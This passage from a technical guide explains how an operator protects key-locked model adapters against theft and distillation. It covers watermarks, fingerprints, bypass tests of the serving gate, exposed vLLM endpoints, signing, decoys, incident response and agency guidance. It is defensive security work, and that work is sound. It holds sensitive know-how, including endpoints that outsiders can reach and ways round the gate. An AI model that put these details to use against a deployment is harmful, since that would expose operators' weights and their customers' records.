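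The agencies also advise providers to change the answers they give to suspected distillers, for example by limiting the depth of the reasoning, or to switch them silently to a weaker model. This can make the collected answers less useful, but the agencies report that distillers use quality checks to detect such countermeasures. A provider that suspects the wrong customer would also be secretly giving worse service to someone who had paid for it. The agencies give no measurements of how well this works.

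### Watermarks and fingerprints

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's answers. In a simple version of a design that Khan cites, a secret rule divides the vocabulary in half at each position, and the model slightly favours one half. In ordinary text, about 500 of every 1,000 tokens would come from the favoured half. The probability of 600 doing so by chance is less than one in a billion.

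A fingerprint marks the model itself. For example, the owner can train it to give an unusual reply to a secret prompt, then try that prompt on a suspect model. (Anthropic's "behavioral fingerprinting" is something else, a way to recognise distillers by their traffic.)

Neither fingerprints nor watermarks prevent copying, as Khan notes, and each suits a different kind of theft. A stolen adapter file contains the trained reply to the secret prompt, and Khan cites fingerprints that survive further training. But someone who distils the model without sending that prompt never collects the reply, so the copy probably won't learn it. A watermark is in every sufficiently long answer, so a copy trained on many answers is more likely to pick it up. Khan did not test either mark on K-OTG, so an operator who wants to rely on one should distil its own model and check whether the copy carries the mark.

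Even a clear mark may have limited legal value. A Chinese compliance specialist told Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) that US companies had lobbied instead of suing because neither US nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation. An operator with a few known clients can ban distillation in their contracts, and a mark found in a client's model would then be evidence of a breach.

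## How can an operator check these assumptions and respond when one fails?

An operator can check most of what a lock depends on by trying actions that should fail, such as sending a request without a key or opening the adapter file from an ordinary account. A missing gate usually changes nothing for authorised users, so the operator can't rely on them to report it.

| Assumption | Control | Test that would show it false | Sign of failure | Response |
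|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hook runs | A counter in the gate, and a server that refuses to start without the gate | Send a keyless request straight to the engine, past the early return | A useful answer, or a counter that does not move | Take the worker out of service, restore the last version that passed, and search the logs back to the last clean test |
| No route avoids the gate | A proxy that admits only named addresses | Send keyless requests to every address, from outside and inside the network | A useful answer, or more requests in the engine's log than in the proxy's | Block the address and look for earlier use of it |
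| Outsiders cannot read the files | Encryption, narrow permissions and a list of all copies | Try to open every copy from an account with no rights to it | The file opens, or an unexpected account appears in the read log | Save the logs, close the access, and assume that someone copied the files unless the logs show otherwise |
| The key service is intact | A policy that names exact measurements, and two people to approve each change | Request the decryption key from an image built without the gate | The service releases the key, or its log shows a release when no server was starting | Stop all releases, restore the policy and replace the keys |
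| The hardware evidence is sound | A list of approved machines in guarded buildings | Request the key from a genuine machine that is not on the list | A release to that machine, or a new published attack on the processor | Stop releases to the affected machines, inspect them, and treat their weights as exposed if an outsider had physical access |

The test in the last row is the weakest. It shows whether the key service enforces its list, but the service can't distinguish a forged report in the name of a listed machine from a real one. Software cannot reliably detect an interposer, so someone has to open the server and look for one.

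### Testing the gate before users arrive

When a request to K-OTG's server has no key, the early return sends the blocking marker before the model runs. Engineers therefore learn little about the hook by sending such a request and checking for the marker. They have to test each safeguard with the others bypassed. For the hook, they can send a keyless request directly to the engine from the private network. The answer may be nonsense or the marker, but it should never be useful.

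Key-token routing always returns an answer, so the operator needs a way to tell which adapter produced it. One way is to add an invented record to the revealing adapter's training data, such as one for a fictional patient with a distinctive name. A request with the key should bring up the name. If a request without the key also brings it up, that request reached the wrong adapter.

The test set should include a missing key, a made-up key, a revoked key, another role's key, a role that the user filled in, and a request for the base model by name. It also needs an authorised request that must succeed, because a crashed server refuses every request and would otherwise pass.

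A missing hook affects every request, so a few prompts are enough to find it. Trained refusals can fail on some prompts and hold on others, so they take many more to test. If an adapter refuses 300 test questions in a row, its true failure rate could still be about 1%. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 refusals in a row.

The tests should run after the server has loaded its files, attached the gate, compiled the model and recorded its graphs. A check before compilation would miss a gate that the compiler drops. A server should start taking requests only if it passes, and a test program that crashes should count as a failure. vLLM's own health check does not cover a gate that the operator has added, so the operator has to connect the test result to whatever controls which workers receive traffic.

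Engineers should also build a copy without the gate and confirm that it does not start, since otherwise they don't know whether the check for a missing gate works.

### Testing every address

The documentation can't safely replace this test. vLLM's security guide lists /inference/v1/generate among the addresses that require the API key, but later lists it among those that attackers can use without credentials. The operator has to test the installed version to find out which is true, and test again after every upgrade.

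An operator can start with the server's own list of web addresses, but it leaves out the gRPC interface, which uses a separate port. A port scan of the server from a neighbouring machine would find that port and any others that supporting software has opened.

Some addresses, such as those that report the server's version or health, can safely answer anyone on the private network. Others need blocking even though they don't return answers from the model. An outsider who can reach /pause can stop the service. The open /detokenize address turns token numbers back into text, so it could expose the key on a server that loads the private tokenizer used for key-token routing. Engineers should try control addresses only on a test copy, because a successful call to /pause or /update_weights would stop the service or change the model's weights.

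Between upgrades, the operator can compare the proxy's logs with the engine's. If the proxy approved 10,400 requests in a day and the engine ran 10,412, twelve requests may have bypassed the proxy. Health checks and retries also cause small differences, so the operator has to learn what is normal for the service.

### What a signature shows

Someone who can write to the model folder could replace an adapter. An operator can detect this by comparing the file's hash, a fingerprint of its exact contents, with one recorded earlier. But an intruder who changes the file can also change a hash stored beside it. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), by the NSA and partner agencies, therefore advises operators to keep hashes in a secure vault or a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device for storing keys.

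A digital signature is more convenient because the operator can store it beside the model. The signer creates it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, publishes a free tool that signs models of any size and format. The aim is to let organisations verify that the models they use are authentic and that nobody has tampered with them (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*).

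Someone who steals the private key could sign a malicious adapter. To reduce this risk, Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes giving the training system a certificate that lasts only long enough to sign one model. A public log records each signature, so a company that watches the log can spot a model that an insider has signed without permission.

An operator of a locked model should sign a list of the files that belong together, including the base model, the adapters, their configuration files, the tokenizer and the gate's code. Signing each file separately would not reveal that one is missing. If someone removes an adapter that locks a feature, the signatures on the remaining files are still valid, but the model is unlocked.

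Signatures don't prevent copying. A stolen adapter is identical to the original, so its signature remains valid, and a buyer could even use it to confirm that the adapter is genuine. A signature check at loading time also doesn't detect later changes in memory, such as those made through /update_weights.

### Decoys and read logs

A read log can reveal copying, but only if the operator turned it on beforehand. An ordinary Linux machine keeps no record of who read a file unless an administrator enables auditing, and Amazon's S3 does not log reads of individual files by default.

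Operators can also plant a decoy, a file that looks like a valuable adapter but no program has reason to open. Any read is suspicious and can set off an alarm. This works best against someone who copies a whole folder, since a thief who knows the real adapter's name will leave the decoy alone. Backup programs and virus scanners read everything, so the alarm has to ignore their accounts, and an intruder using one of those accounts would not set it off. The decoy also has to be outside any folder from which the server automatically loads adapters.

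### Guidance for companies that run someone else's model

The NSA's guidance suits a company with a small adapter well, because it is written for organisations that run other developers' AI systems on their own premises or in a private cloud. It recommends encrypting stored weights, keeping the keys in a hardware security module, requiring two people for access to weights, and isolating weight storage. It also recommends outside penetration tests, a full evaluation before each new model version goes live, and a way to cut off suspicious users or all incoming connections at once.

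Two of the agencies' recommendations need care with a locked model. The first is to log inputs, outputs and intermediate states. In K-OTG, these logs could contain role keys and unscrambled hidden states, so they need as much protection as the adapter. The second is to be able to return quickly to the last good version, but doing so could make a revoked key valid again. Operators can avoid this by keeping the list of revoked keys outside the backup.

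NIST is adapting its general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, to AI. The project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists five uses the project will cover, including adapting a language model. The page got its current name in October 2026, after an executive order told agencies to stop saying "artificial intelligence". It still offers only an outline from January, which covers predictive systems, such as software that forecasts machine failures.

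The outline by NIST (2026) is still useful. Under least privilege, NIST suggests giving each inference service its own identity, with access only to the data and model files it needs. This would keep an intruder on one worker from fetching other adapters. The proposed additions also include controls for stored information, file integrity and fail-safe procedures, such as a gate that blocks serving when a check breaks. NIST assumes that the organisation already has a full set of ordinary controls for a moderate-impact system, which a small company may not have. It plans to finish the series in 2027.

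### Guidance for frontier developers

RAND's study of weight security sorts defences into five levels according to the attackers they should withstand. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it. The table shows the measures that matter most for a locked model.

| Level | Attackers | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Access control and an access log |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | All keys in a key management system, monitoring of weight copies, outside security reviews |
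| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Approval by several people, checks against a known good configuration, decoys, limits on use per credential |
| 4 | Leading state-sponsored groups in their standard operations | Trusted execution environments, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Weight storage on a completely isolated network |

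Nevo and colleagues wrote for frontier models, and assume that the weights take up terabytes and are easier to protect from theft because of their size. This doesn't hold for adapters. A limit on outgoing data that made a one-terabyte model take at least a year to steal would still let out 2.7 GB a day, enough to steal a 48.6 MB adapter in about 26 minutes. Nevo and colleagues also see no value in securing copies of a public model, which is true of a public base model but not of a private adapter trained on it.

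Level 2 is a realistic target for a small company, and the experts whom Nevo and colleagues interviewed largely agreed on what it should contain. But it does not cover insiders, whom Nevo and colleagues call one of the biggest risks at that level. A small company can also afford to adopt decoys, configuration checks and approval by a second person from level 3. Level 5 was out of reach when the study appeared in 2024. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which builds on the study, cites government rules for rooms that hold classified information and for stray electronic emissions, which few companies with a small adapter need to consider.

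Level 3's limit on use per credential has to count answers, not requests, because vLLM by default lets one request ask for up to 16,384 answers. That is more than the 15,000 samples that Shaaban and Elmahallawy drew in their extraction test. An operator who keeps this default and allows 200 requests a day still allows up to about 3.3 million answers. The suggested maximum in vLLM for public services is 64 or 128 answers per request, and an operator guarding private records could set it to 1.

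Companies can voluntarily follow the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act (Zacherl, 2025, *Code of Practice*, reproduces the text on an unofficial website). The code's security commitment applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, which CSET describes as models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Training Llama 3.2 3B for one pass over 5,000 examples of 500 tokens each would take about 5 × 10¹⁶ operations, some 200 million times fewer. The code also exempts any model less capable than one that the public can download.

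Companies that sign the chapter define which attackers they want to stop, then adopt the listed measures or alternatives that achieve the same objectives. For unreleased weights, the measures include:

- a secure register of every device and location that stores the weights
- alerts when someone copies them to an unmanaged device
- encryption with at least 256-bit security, with the keys in a protected chip
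- decryption only into memory that does not keep its contents when the power goes off
- a check, at least every six months, of which people and programs have access

The register and the access check would cost a small company little, and they address the forgotten copies that make adapters hard to protect. The company can adopt both without signing anything, though according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of general-purpose models without systemic risk may also sign the chapter.

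### A worked incident: one week of open permissions

Suppose the company with the database assistant protects it with K-OTG. On a Monday, an engineer copies the adapter folder to a shared server for a speed test. The folder contains the 48.6 MB adapter, its configuration file, and a settings file with the role keys and the server secret. All 40 accounts on the server can read these files. A weekly permission check finds the folder the following Monday.

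The security team should save the logs before changing anything. If the server deletes read records after seven days, those from the first day are about to disappear. The team can then restrict access to the folder and look for other copies, starting with the backups. Nightly backups may have saved the folder seven times, along with its open permissions.

If complete logs show that only the engineer read the files, the incident may be over, although replacing the keys is still a sensible precaution that takes little effort. If there are no logs, the team should assume that someone copied the adapter, even if the exposure was brief, because the file takes about four seconds to copy over a 100-megabit connection.

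If a decoy in the same folder has raised no alert, that is only weak evidence that the adapter is safe. Suppose the team initially estimates a 10% chance that someone copied the adapter, and the decoy would detect half of such thefts. The lack of an alert lowers that estimate only to about 5%.

The team should replace the server secret, the role keys, and any storage passwords or access tokens in the folder. The adapter may have memorised the role keys, so they would need replacing even if the settings file had been outside the folder. The login service can issue new keys the same day, translate them to the old ones internally, and reject the old ones from users. The team should search the request logs for unusual use of the old keys during the week.

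To retire the old keys completely, the team has to train a new adapter. Khan's script for building the training data takes the list of role keys as an input, so the team can change the list and rerun the script. Training should start from the base model, because an adapter trained from the old one might still answer to the old keys. Every worker also needs a restart, because Khan's hooks convert the keys into token numbers only once, at installation. Afterwards, the old keys should fail on every address.

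With key-token routing, the team would replace the key token and refit the router, and could keep both adapters. With feature-locking adapters, there may be no key to revoke, but a thief could use the public base model to test prompts against the lock, so the team should run its own attacks and retrain if any succeed.

Changing the keys or retraining the adapter doesn't affect a copy that has already been stolen. If the training data included customers' records, the team should try to extract them from its own adapter to get a rough idea of what the thief could find. A failed attempt doesn't prove that the records are safe, since the thief can keep trying indefinitely. The company may also have to report a breach of personal data, which EU law generally requires within 72 hours of discovery.

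The loss would be much smaller if the adapter had been encrypted and its key stored elsewhere. The team could then encrypt its own copies with a new key and destroy every copy of the old one, leaving the stolen file unreadable unless the cipher is broken. The NSA advises operators to plan for deleting keys irretrievably. A thief who obtained a forgotten backup of the old key could still decrypt the file, so the company's list of copies has to include keys as well as weights.
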